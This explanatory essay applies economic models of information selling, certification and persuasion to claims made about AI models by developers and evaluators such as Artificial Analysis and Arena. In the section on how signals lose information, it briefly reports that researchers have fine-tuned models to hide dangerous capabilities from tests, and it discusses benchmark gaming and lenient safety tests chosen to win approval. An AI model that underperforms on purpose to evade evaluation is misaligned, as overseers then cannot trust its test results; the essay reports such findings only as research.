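# Why sellers of AI capability and safety claims degrade their own signals

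## Who sells claims about AI systems and what makes a claim informative

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish claims about them, including test scores and assessments of how much harm a model could do. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers, so that anyone can compare models on the same footing. Other organisations run their own tests and sell the findings as ratings, audits or data. Outsiders rely heavily on these claims because they cannot judge a model's quality from its code and seldom have the money or skill to test it themselves. Economists have found conditions under which a seller who knows more than its customers earns more by telling them less than it knows. Whether those conditions hold for AI depends on who is selling, who is buying, and what the buyers can do with what they learn.

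### Two kinds of seller

A developer is a company that builds and sells an AI model and makes claims about it, charging only for the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a review of about 100 publications critical of benchmarks, describes benchmark scores as part of the marketing companies use to attract customers and investors. It also mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Since nobody buys the score itself, any return on that money comes through sales of the model and through investment.

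An evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests, ranks, rates or audits models. Commercial evaluators sell the information they produce. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models from many developers, charges small organisations $417 a month per seat for data and reports, and also offers larger firms custom benchmarking and strategic advice. It earns its money mainly by selling detailed data and custom evaluations to AI companies, according to *AI模型激增挑戰產業 透明評估公司成「裁判」* (林, 2026). Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare anonymous answers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service has $100 million in annualised revenue. Some evaluators, such as METR and Epoch AI, are non-profit research organisations.

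A developer gains whenever buyers think better of its model, rightly or wrongly. A commercial evaluator makes money by selling reports, and how much a user will pay depends on what the report lets them do. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) states the underlying principle, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, that information has value only to the extent that it affects behaviour. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022) frames the seller's problem as deciding how much information to sell and at what price.

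### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Many people act on claims about AI without paying for them, but for convenience we call them all buyers. Companies use scores to choose a supplier, and investors use them to decide where to put capital. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that money flowing to high scorers strengthens the incentive to chase high scores. Regulators see leaderboards, technical reports and audits, but cannot directly observe what a model can do. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The public mostly sees scores in the news.

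A single benchmark result can affect a large amount of funding. In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran a speech-to-text benchmark, and the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) lists that result as one cause of a 25-year slump in interest and funding.

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. Some goods are called credence goods because the buyer can never judge their quality and has to take it on trust. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaces a sound part gets back a working car and can't tell that the repair was unnecessary. *Contesting fake news* (2025) cites a definition of credence goods by attributes that "remain undetected even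 after consumption".

Dave and colleagues classify AI capability as a credence good, which seems too strong for some uses. A firm that has a model write software will find out within weeks whether the software runs, though it will learn nothing about the model it turned down. But the firm can't learn from any amount of ordinary use whether the model leaks private data once in a million conversations, and someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the illness.

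Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) documents a case where paying customers miss a loss of quality. Some developers publish the numerical parameters of a trained model, and any hosting company can then run the model and sell access to it. The host can save money by storing the parameters with fewer digits or by capping the length of answers, but the customer orders the model by name and sees fluent text either way. Of 103 such hosted services, 24 scored statistically below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the same model. Few customers would run the tests used to establish this, which included 500 tasks using software tools, run three times each, 250 science questions, run ten times each, and a set of questions about very long documents, run 25 times each.

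Buyers of credence goods tend to look for an independent opinion. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites Cathy Wessells's view that consumers generally trust an independent third party over a producer's own claims. Evaluators meet this demand, but a customer who cannot judge a model can rarely judge a test of it.

### What makes one signal better than another

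A signal is anything a buyer observes, such as a score, a grade or a report, that should change their estimate of a system's quality or risk. It is informative to the extent that it improves its users' decisions.

Suppose a buyer must choose between two models. One is better, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the better one. Choosing it brings a gain of 100, and choosing the other brings nothing. Without information the buyer can only guess, and expects 50. Now add a benchmark that puts the better model first with probability q, where q is at least one half. A buyer who follows the benchmark expects 100q, so the benchmark is worth

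100q − 50.

The benchmark is worth 30 at q = 0.8, 10 at q = 0.6, and nothing at q = 0.5, where it is no more accurate than a coin toss. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, derives the same formula with a prize of 1 instead of 100.

When the benchmark is right 80% of the time, the developer of the worse model wins the sale 20 times in 100. When it is right 60% of the time, that developer wins 40 times, and the developer of the better model drops from 80 wins to 60. A developer that knows its model is worse therefore has a reason to prefer the less accurate benchmark. An evaluator paid by this buyer has no such reason, because the buyer would pay up to 30 for the more accurate benchmark and at most 10 for the less accurate one. An evaluator could profit from the less accurate one only if the situation were different, for example if there were several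 buyers with different needs or if someone else were paying.

A buyer with different stakes would value the same benchmark differently. Some signals are still better than others for every user, and Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when. Under the definition he adopted, one signal is more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every possible decision. No one can check every possible decision, so Blackwell looked for a condition on the signals themselves. Someone who holds the better signal must be able to produce the other from it by adding random errors or discarding detail, without looking at the truth again. Economists call the signal produced this way a garbling. For cases with two possible states of the world, such as the choice between two models, Blackwell proved that one signal is more informative than another exactly when the second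 is a garbling of the first. Other statisticians extended the result beyond two states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

In the example, if a seller reverses the ranking of the benchmark with q = 0.8 at random one time in three, the ranking is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Anyone who has the more accurate benchmark can produce the less accurate one this way, but nobody can recover the more accurate one from the less accurate one. So no buyer who understands both has any reason to prefer the benchmark with q = 0.6.

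Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and there are two tests for it. A lenient test passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones, so a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to two in three, and a fail proves it unsafe. A strict test fails every unsafe model and half of the safe ones, so a pass proves the model safe, and a fail still leaves a one in three chance that it is. Which test is better depends on who is using it. The lenient test is useless to a hospital that wants to be 90% sure a model is safe before using it. A hobbyist who will try any model with more than a one in five chance of being safe gains nothing from the strict test, because they would go ahead even after a fail.

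### How a signal loses information

The simplest loss is noise, meaning random error in the score. Artificial Analysis used to run each question of its long-document test ten times, and the average result had a margin of error of plus or minus 4.7 points. It reduced the margin to 2.6 points by using 25 runs and improving its marking procedure. A four-point gap between two services could easily have been chance under the old procedure but probably is not under the new one. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, of which no more than ten involved repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

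A seller can also publish a coarse category, such as a pass or a risk level, instead of a score. If two models both passed, a buyer choosing between them again has to guess, with an expected gain of 50, even if the evaluator's files show that one scored much higher.

Omission includes leaving out results and leaving out details of the test setup, such as the prompts, tools, software, sampling settings and computing budget behind a score. Small changes in a prompt or its formatting can shift scores significantly, so a score without its setup is hard to interpret. Only four of the same 24 benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

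An omission may not hurt a buyer with a simple decision, but it can hurt a more cautious one. Suppose a benchmark is right 75% of the time, and an evaluator runs it twice, independently, but publishes only the first run. The buyer in the example loses nothing, because one run is worth 25 and so are two, since the buyer can only guess when the runs disagree. A buyer who will change suppliers only when at least 85% sure loses a lot, because two runs that agree are right 90% of the time, while a single run never takes this buyer past 75%. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* uses the same pair of signals to illustrate garbling, since seeing one run amounts to seeing both and forgetting one.

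Selective reporting is publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Each published number may be true, but a reader cannot tell how many others there were. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) models this for markets such as vehicles and real estate, where a seller buys verifiable pieces of information about an asset from an intermediary and chooses which ones to show potential buyers. Those buyers do not see which pieces the seller bought, so a seller who buys more than the market expects and gets bad news can show only the expected pieces without being detected. A developer that runs more tests than outsiders know about is in much the same position.

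Training for the test changes the model, not the report. Eriksson and colleagues recount that in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems that had gone online before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier problems and their answers. Developers can also train a model to score lower, and researchers have fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities from tests of dangerous capabilities. Some evaluators respond by keeping their questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its Decision Index from 25% to 45%, in part to guard against gaming.

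Buyers who take a signal at face value lose more than buyers who know how the seller produced it and can discount it. Suppose the buyer in the example passes over a benchmark that is right 70% of the time for one they believe is right 80% of the time. If the true figure for the second is 60%, the buyer ends up with a benchmark 10 percentage points less accurate than the one they rejected.

### Claims an outsider can verify, and motives nobody can see

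A claim is verifiable if an outsider with suitable access could find it false. "This version of the model answered 82% of the questions in this public test, with this setup" is verifiable because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, while "We take safety seriously" is not. Many claims fall in between, such as a score on a private test or from an internal version of a model that no customer can use.

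A seller who fears exposure can distort an unverifiable claim, but can mislead with a verifiable one only by leaving things out. Even a verified claim can be uninformative. GPT-4's success on the old Codeforces problems was real and repeatable, but it was a poor guide to how the model would do on new ones.

Outsiders can often see that something is missing from a claim, but rarely why. A hosting company whose model scores below the reference may have sacrificed accuracy to save money or, as Artificial Analysis also notes, shipped a bug. The customer sees the same low accuracy either way. Repeated runs cost money, and a team facing a release date may skip them. Test questions can get into training data by accident because developers gather that data from the web in bulk. Even evaluators with nothing to hide make mistakes. Artificial Analysis, for example, had to correct the answer keys to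 two questions in its long-document test.

Good tests are also hard to build. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. In most of the positive images, the patient already had a chest drain, which is the treatment, and the model had learned to spot the drain. Its performance fell by over 20% once researchers removed those images, so the original result was misleading even though nobody had intended it to be. Dave and colleagues likewise found, in a simulation of the evaluation market, that scores could drift away from user satisfaction even when the simulation included no gaming strategy.

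A buyer might endorse some reasons for withholding information. A developer that publishes exactly which hacking tasks its model completed, and how, gives attackers a guide. An evaluator that publishes its questions lets developers train on them. Contracts with customers may also forbid a developer or evaluator from releasing data.

Evidence that developers withhold results strategically has to come from which results are missing. Cost and haste should remove good and bad results about equally often, so they are a poor explanation if the unpublished results are worse on average than the published ones. Security concerns are harder to rule out, because the results that are most dangerous to publish are often also the ones that would most embarrass the developer.

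## Why an information seller may add noise

An evaluator with a single customer has no reason to add noise to the information it sells, but it may have one when several customers use the same information against one another. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) shows that when investors all trade the same asset, the only seller of information about it may earn more by selling signals less accurate than its own.

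### How traders give away what they know

Suppose a research firm learns that a share trading at $50 is worth $60, and sells this information in a report. If only one small trader buys the report, that trader can get shares at close to $50. If a thousand traders buy it, they all order shares at once and push the price towards $60, so each makes less per share. Traders who didn't buy the report see the price rise and infer that somebody has good news. Customers who foresee this will offer less for the report.

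If only informed trading moved the price, anyone could work out the news from the price and nobody would pay for the report. Economists therefore include in their models people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Because these people trade at random, others can't be sure whether a price rise reflects good news or a large order from someone with savings to invest.

The seller can slow the leak by selling to fewer traders or by adding random errors to the signal, which makes its customers trade more cautiously. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that Admati and Pfleiderer found conditions under which the seller does best with either method, both, or neither.

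### Two traders and one signal

A small example shows how errors can raise the seller's income. Two traders each try to pick which one of ten shares is about to rise. If only one is right, that trader earns 10, but if both are right, they bid up the price and earn 3 each. A wrong pick loses 2, and staying out costs nothing. Because a blind guess loses money on average, traders without a signal stay out, and traders offered one will pay up to the full profit they expect from it.

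A perfect signal sold to both traders earns them 3 each, so the seller collects 6. Now suppose each trader gets a signal that is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. A trader who is right then earns 3 with probability q and 10 with probability 1 − q. Allowing for wrong picks, each trader expects

q × [3q + 10(1 − q)] − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 7q² − 2.

This is highest at q = 6/7, where it is 22/7, or about 3.14. The seller then collects about 6.29, nearly 5% more than it gets for perfect signals. Each trader is now wrong one time in seven but is sometimes the only one who is right, and the gain from that more than covers the losses.

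| What the seller offers | Each buyer pays | Seller collects |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal to both | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy 6/7, separate errors | 3.14 | 6.29 |
| Accuracy 6/7, the same errors | 2.29 | 4.57 |
| Perfect signal to one trader | 10 | 10 |

Errors help only if they differ between the traders. If both get the same flawed signal, they are right or wrong at the same time, so neither ever earns the 10.

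An exclusive sale earns the seller more than any other option in the table. If the other payoffs stay fixed, adding errors pays only when being the only trader who is right earns more than 8, and even then an exclusive sale pays more. So this seller would add noise only if it could not credibly promise exclusivity. That promise is hard to keep, because after selling the signal to the first trader for 10, the seller could offer it to the second for 3. A first trader who expected this would refuse to pay 10.

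The advantage of noise also depends on how well a trader can do without the signal. If there are only two shares to choose from, a blind guess is right half the time. Guessing earns 0.5 on average against a perfectly informed rival and 1 against a rival with a 6/7 signal. Each trader subtracts what they could earn by guessing from what they will pay for the signal. The seller then earns 5 from perfect signals and only about 4.29 from noisy ones.

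### How much noise the seller adds

In a market with many traders, the value of a signal is what it adds to the information already in the price. García and Urošević (2011), in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets*, give formulas for a seller who knows the asset's value exactly. Let s be the precision of the signal sold, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the errors the seller adds. If every trader buys, and the units are chosen so that the asset's value has a variance of 1, their formulas imply that each trader pays

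(1/2τ) × log[1 + s/(1 + s²/k²)].

τ measures how much traders dislike risk, and k is τ multiplied by the amount of random trading per trader. The s in the numerator represents the direct benefit of a more precise signal. The s² in the denominator represents the part that leaks into the price, and it grows faster than s.

Each trader pays the most when the signal's precision, s, equals k. If k is 2, the seller does best with a precision of 2. A signal of precision 8 would sell for only 56% as much, no more than one of precision 0.5. A perfect signal sold to everyone would be worthless because the market price would reveal it. More random trading makes informed orders harder to spot, which raises k, so the seller adds less noise.

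As in the two-trader example, the seller wants each customer to have separate errors, so that across many traders the errors cancel out and do not affect the price. A data vendor could prepare different errors for each client, but *Skill Acquisition and Data Sales* (Huang, Xiong and Yang, 2019) mentions a more natural way to get the same result, which is to present the data so vaguely that each investor reads it differently.

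### Markets where the answer changes

Huang and colleagues found that a seller adds noise only if its own data are accurate. A seller with poor data instead makes the data as easy to use as it can, because its customers' trades reveal little.

García and Urošević showed that the answer also depends on why people trade randomly. If they share a common cause, such as a panic that makes everyone want cash, total random trading grows in proportion to the number of traders. The seller then serves everyone and adds a moderate amount of noise, as in the formula above. If people trade for separate personal reasons, their orders largely cancel, so the total among a million traders varies by only about a thousand typical orders. Selling a reasonably accurate signal to any fixed share of the traders would then produce enough informed trading to outweigh the random orders and reveal the information.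 The seller instead picks the lowest precision that customers will accept and sells to a share of traders that shrinks as the market grows.

García and Urošević see support for this version in three studies from the 1990s, which found that investment newsletters contained little information. But the newsletters would also have contained little information if their writers had known nothing to begin with.

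Large traders know that their own orders move the price. García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, found that when traders take this into account, the seller should either sell very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or sell information as precise as possible to a small number. The two-trader example favours the second option because its traders don't mind risk. Real traders limit how much they stake on one asset, so the seller may need many of them to make full use of what it knows. Selling imprecise information to many traders is better for the seller when spreading risk matters more than competition between traders.

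A seller can also avoid the leak by running an investment fund and selling shares in it to customers, who never see the research behind it. Bergemann and Bonatti recount that the seller earns more this way than by selling the information directly when each customer's trades greatly reduce the information's value to the others.

### Buyers who gain from acting alike

Outside financial markets, information can become more valuable to one customer when another customer also has it. In *Information Sale and Competition*, Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) modelled a forecaster who sells demand predictions to competing firms, each of which already has a rough forecast of its own.

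First suppose the firms compete by setting prices. A firm that expects strong demand wants to charge more, and it can do so more safely if its rivals also raise their prices. The forecast is worth more to each firm when its rivals have it too, so the seller offers full accuracy to everyone.

Now suppose the firms compete by deciding how much to produce. If they all learn that demand will be strong, they all expand and drive down the price. Each firm would prefer its rivals not to know. Even so, the seller blurs the forecast only if this effect is strong enough. Let β measure how a firm's best choice responds to the average choice of the others. It is positive if the firm wants to move with the others and negative if it wants to move the opposite way. The seller offers full accuracy to everyone unless

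β < −(1 + seller's precision / firm's own precision).

If the seller's forecast is twice as precise as the firms' own, the threshold is −3. With β at −5, the seller can sell the full forecast to 60% of the firms, or sell every firm a forecast with a third of the precision. Both bring in the same profit, about 7% more than selling the full forecast to every firm. With β at −20, the gain is about 120%, but rivalry removes most of the forecast's value, and the seller earns less than 4% of what it would make from firms that did not compete.

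As in Admati and Pfleiderer's market, the seller adds a separate error to each firm's forecast. Bimpikis and colleagues also found that the seller has more reason to add noise to the forecast or restrict it when firms can infer what their rivals know from their rivals' actions.

When buyers compete intensely, a seller can gain by deliberately misleading some of them, not just by adding random errors. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* describes a platform that tells merchants which product to show a shopper. The platform can charge one merchant more by recommending the right product to that merchant and the wrong one to its rivals. But merchants will ignore advice they know is often wrong, so the platform has to be right often enough that they keep following it. Some merchants pay even though the advice is useless to them, because paying keeps the platform from always giving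 their rivals the right answer.

### Weaker versions for buyers who need less

A seller may also degrade information when its buyers don't compete with each other. Bergemann and Bonatti describe a model they built with Alex Smolin, in which a customer who is unsure what to do gains more from the information than one who is nearly certain. The seller would like to charge the unsure customer more, but it cannot see what a customer already believes. So it offers a full version at a high price and a weaker one at a low price, and designs the weaker one so that it doesn't tempt customers who would pay for the full version.

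Suppose the right choice about whether to use an AI model is worth 100 and the wrong choice is worth nothing. One customer thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is safe and would use it. Another puts the chance at 20% and would reject it. A perfect test is worth 40 to the first customer, who would otherwise be wrong 40% of the time, and 20 to the second. A seller who offers only the perfect test makes 40, either by charging the first customer 40 or by charging each customer 20.

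The seller adds the strict test from earlier, which fails every unsafe model and half of the safe ones. This test raises the first customer's chance of being right from 60% to 70% and the second customer's from 80% to 90%, so each values it at 10. The seller charges 10 for the strict test and 40 for the perfect one. The first customer gains nothing by switching to the strict test and buys the perfect one. The second customer buys the strict test, so the seller makes 50 in total.

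Random errors in both directions would not have worked. A test that is right equally often for safe and unsafe models is worthless to the second customer unless it is right more than 80% of the time. Above that level, it is worth 20 more to the first customer than to the second. The first customer would therefore switch to it unless the seller cut the price of the perfect test to 20 or less, and the total would never exceed 40. Cai and Velegkas (2020) make a similar point in *How to Sell Information Optimally*, where a test that is right 70% of the time in either case has no value to anyone who was already at least 70% sure.

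Bergemann and Bonatti conclude that a seller in this model never gains by adding unbiased noise. The seller makes the weaker version by revealing only part of its data. With two possible states and two possible actions, each customer faces at most one kind of error, as with the strict test.

A buyer of a cheaper product can still be well informed. *Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2025) gives the example of a concert promoter who wants to tell students from professionals and may already know who lives in a house and who lives in a flat. A data broker sells complete data for $15 and a list of who is married for $11.60. The list is worth nothing on its own, but combined with the housing data it identifies every student. Promoters with or without the housing data pay the full value of the broker's information to them, and both end up perfectly informed.

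Bimpikis and colleagues also describe information products that vary in detail or timing. The market research firm IRI sold a basic report for around $10,000 and a more detailed one for $100,000 to $500,000. Some financial data providers give selected subscribers figures a few seconds before everyone else.

### Selling to one's own competitor

The seller may compete with the buyer. A developer that has worked out why models fail at some task could sell its findings to another developer, but would then face a stronger rival. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) adds this loss to the menu model. Suppose a right decision gains the buyer 100 and costs the seller 60. Full information is worth 50 to a buyer who would otherwise guess between two options, and it costs the seller 30, so any price between 30 and 50 benefits both. If a right decision costs the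 seller more than it gains the buyer, the seller does best by withholding everything.

Before that point, the seller often gains nothing from offering a weaker version. If there are two types of buyer and both would make the same choice without the seller's information, the seller's best menu contains only full information. The same is true for a continuous range of buyers if their beliefs meet a regularity condition. In these cases, as competition gets stronger, the seller raises the price and fewer buyers purchase, but those who do still get full information.

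### How well AI evaluation fits

Rival developers who buy private diagnostics are the closest match in AI to the buyers in these models. If an evaluator discovers why many AI models make a certain kind of programming error, a developer that alone learns the cause can fix its model and win customers, but when every developer learns it, they all fix the problem and none gains an advantage. The evaluator might earn more by selling an exclusive report, or vaguer reports that leave each developer to guess at a different cause. Artificial Analysis and Arena both sell evaluations, so they would have the opportunity to do this.

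These economic models still fit the AI market only loosely. In them, every buyer wants the same information, such as the value of a share or the strength of demand. A developer mostly wants to know about the flaws in its own AI system, and a report on those may be of little use to anyone else. Adding noise is also profitable only when buyers compete intensely. If developers specialise in different kinds of customer, a competitor's improvement may reduce their profits too little for competition to reach the threshold that Bimpikis and colleagues found.

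Most of these models also have only one seller. But a developer unhappy with a vague report can hire another evaluator or run its own tests, which limits what the first evaluator gains by withholding detail. Buyers in the models know how noisy their signals are and pay accordingly, so these results don't explain why an evaluator would deceive its customers by secretly corrupting its scores.

Readers of a free public leaderboard are a much worse match for the investors in Admati and Pfleiderer's market. They pay nothing, so the evaluator can't earn more from them by changing how accurate the scores are. They also seldom reduce one another's gains. A hospital that picks a better model for transcribing notes doesn't hurt another hospital that picks the same one. Some readers even benefit from choosing the same model, because a widely used model attracts more compatible software. A leaderboard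 also shows everyone the same scores, so its readers share any errors, whereas a seller in Admati and Pfleiderer's market tries to avoid shared errors. Investors who trade on leaderboard results do compete with one another, but the evaluator would have to sell them the results privately to profit from that competition.

An evaluator that relies on developers for access to their models might have a different reason to add noise to its results. Bergemann and Bonatti describe a data broker that pays consumers for information and sells it to a firm that sets prices. The consumers want compensation because the firm will use the information to charge them more. Adding noise makes the firm's prices respond less to what any one consumer reveals, so consumers accept less compensation. In some medium-sized markets, the broker can profit from noisy data but not from exact data. A developer might similarly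 be more willing to share an unreleased model with an evaluator that publishes imprecise results. The analogy is limited because a developer can also gain from a good result, while these consumers only lose from better information.

This theory is not backed by evidence about AI evaluators. None of these economists studied one, and their work does not show that one has ever added noise on purpose. The extra runs that Artificial Analysis added to its long-document test are evidence against the theory, because more runs reduce noise. Unexplained noise in an evaluator's scores would not settle the question, because it could come from running too few tests or from trying to stop developers tuning their models to the test. Rival customers could provide better evidence by comparing their private reports on the same model. If the evaluator had one precise result but gave each customer a different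 figure, it would be doing what Admati and Pfleiderer's seller does.

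## Pass marks, grades and risk levels that hide detail

Certifiers inspect products, usually for a fee from the seller, and choose what to reveal to buyers. They often measure quality in detail but publish only a pass or a broad grade, which can be accurate and still hide most of what they found. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

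### Why a certifier can earn more by revealing less

Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller knows its own product's quality, but buyers don't. The certifier charges every seller the same fee.

First, let the certifier reveal exact quality for a fee f. A seller of quality x who pays ends up with x − f. If that seller is the weakest one willing to pay, everyone below it goes without a certificate, and uncertified products sell for their average quality, x/2. The seller is indifferent when x − f = x/2, which gives x = 2f. All sellers above 2f pay, so the certifier earns

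f × (1 − 2f).

The best fee is 1/4. Half the sellers pay it, and the certifier earns 1/8.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to anyone who pays, whatever the quality. If every seller buys one, certified products sell for the overall average, 1/2. If buyers also believe that uncertified products are worthless, a seller without a certificate gets nothing, so each seller will pay up to 1/2. The certifier then earns 1/2, four times as much as before. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and sellers of excellent products buy it only so that buyers don't assume their products are worthless.

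A low pass mark works almost as well for the certifier. With a pass mark of p, certified products are worth (1 + p)/2 on average and uncertified ones p/2. The difference is always 1/2, so the certifier can charge 1/2 wherever it sets the mark, and raising the mark only reduces its number of customers.

| What the certifier reveals | Fee | Sellers who pay | Certifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
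| Whether quality is above 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Whether quality is above 0.05 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.475 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

### What buyers believe about sellers who refuse

If every seller has a certificate, buyers never see an uncertified product, so experience can't correct their beliefs about what one is worth. Sellers would pay at most 0.2 for the empty certificate if buyers valued an uncertified product at 0.3, and nothing if buyers valued it at 0.5. The certifier earns more from the empty certificate than from the exact test only if buyers value an uncertified product at less than 3/8.

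Buyers have more reason to be pessimistic about uncertified products if some bad sellers refuse certification. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes a version in which only the worst possible seller refuses, so buyers are right to assume the worst about a product without a certificate.

Sellers must also know how good their product is. If they don't, refusing a test reveals nothing about it, and a seller who refuses can still charge the average price. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lizzeri's certifier would then earn nothing. The paper finds that a certifier can still profit from uninformed sellers if buyers can't see who has taken the test, because buyers may then suspect that any seller without a published score is hiding a bad one.

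AI developers fall in between, since they know more about their models than outsiders do but can't predict everything the models will do. Celik and Strausz studied sellers with such partial knowledge. Their certifier offers several contracts at different prices, and each seller's choice reveals what it already knows. But the certifier limits tests that would tell sellers something new. More informative tests for weak sellers would also attract strong sellers, who are more likely to do well, and the certifier would have to leave strong sellers more profit to keep them on the contract meant for them. If AI certifiers behaved this way, they would neglect risks that developers themselves don't understand.

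The certifier in the example hides detail partly because it charges every seller the same fee. It could instead reveal exact quality to buyers, charge each seller a fee equal to that quality, and still earn 1/2 on average. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show more generally that a certifier can earn the same maximum profit with a flat fee as with fees that depend on the result, but that with a flat fee it has to hide some detail to do so. However, charging more for better results rewards a certifier for inflating them, which is why reformers in the United States proposed flat fees for credit raters.

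The example also takes quality as given. If a certificate brings in the same price whatever the quality, sellers have no reason to spend money improving their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that a certifier must reveal some information to give sellers that incentive. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality directly. McClure's slides on the paper, *Albano and Lizzeri (2001)*, attribute the shortfall to sellers not receiving the full benefit of an improvement. The certifier's most profitable options in this model range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure, so profit alone doesn't determine how much buyers learn.

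### How competition can bring the detail back

Suppose a competitor offers an exact test for 1/4 while the first certifier keeps selling its empty certificate for 1/2. A seller with the empty certificate has nothing left after paying the fee, so every seller with a quality above 1/4 gains by switching. Only sellers with a quality of 1/4 or less would keep the empty certificate, and buyers would no longer pay 1/2 for their products. If competition lowers the fee for the exact test to 0.05, the top 90% of sellers will reveal their exact quality. Lizzeri likewise found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

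Buyers can also learn a lot when many certifiers each publish only a pass. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) mentions a model with a certifier for every possible pass mark. Each seller goes to the strictest certifier it can satisfy, so its choice reveals its quality. A few certifiers may reveal much less. In the credit rating model in *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019), one certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets the minimum, so buyers can tell apart only a few broad groups.

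### Tests that pass just enough bad models

A developer that designs its own safety test can gain from a coarse result even if it reports the result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report all the findings to the judge. The same reasoning applies to a developer seeking a regulator's approval.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is safe and will approve it if the chance is at least 50%. Without a test, the regulator rejects the model. With a perfect test, the developer gets approval 30% of the time. The developer does best with a test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass, so a pass means a 50% chance that the model is safe, just enough for approval. The developer gets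 approval 60% of the time, even though the regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it.

The regulator gets no benefit from this test. It would be right about 70 of the 100 models if it rejected them all without a test. With the test, it correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70. A perfect test would have made it right about all 100.

A stricter regulator forces the developer to offer a better test. If approval required a 90% chance of safety, the developer could let only about three unsafe models through with the 30 safe ones. A more trusting regulator, one that already thought the model had a 60% chance of being safe, would approve it without a test, so the developer would do best not to run one.

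Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer starts with the same beliefs as the regulator and can't hide or change a test's result. In practice, a developer has usually learned a good deal about its AI model while building it, so a regulator might treat the choice of a lenient test as a warning. The developer can also try a test in private before committing to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis fits best when an outsider runs a test that the developer chose in advance.

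### When coarse grades tell the public more

Coarse grades can sometimes inform buyers better than exact ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen studied a certifier that wants only to inform the public and found that it should still withhold some detail. A mediocre seller may refuse an exact grade but accept a pass that it shares with better sellers. The public then learns something about a seller that would otherwise have gone uncertified.

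In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, c measures the time and trouble of applying for a certificate. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, only sellers above 2c apply for exact grading, by the same calculation as before. With a pass mark of 0.5, half of all sellers apply as long as c is no more than 0.5. They also consider an "honours" scheme, which gives a plain pass to sellers between c and 2c and an exact grade to those above 2c. They measure what the public doesn't know by the average squared error in its estimates of quality, which would be about 0.083 without certification.

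| Scheme | Share certified, c = 0.1 | Error, c = 0.1 | Share certified, c = 0.4 | Error, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 80% | 0.0007 | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or nothing | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | 90% | 0.0002 | 60% | 0.011 |

A plain pass loses a lot of information when the cost of applying, c, is low, and it beats exact grading only when c is above about 0.31. The honours scheme beats exact grading at both costs because it certifies an additional group of sellers and still grades the best ones exactly. With other distributions of quality, a plain pass can be the best scheme.

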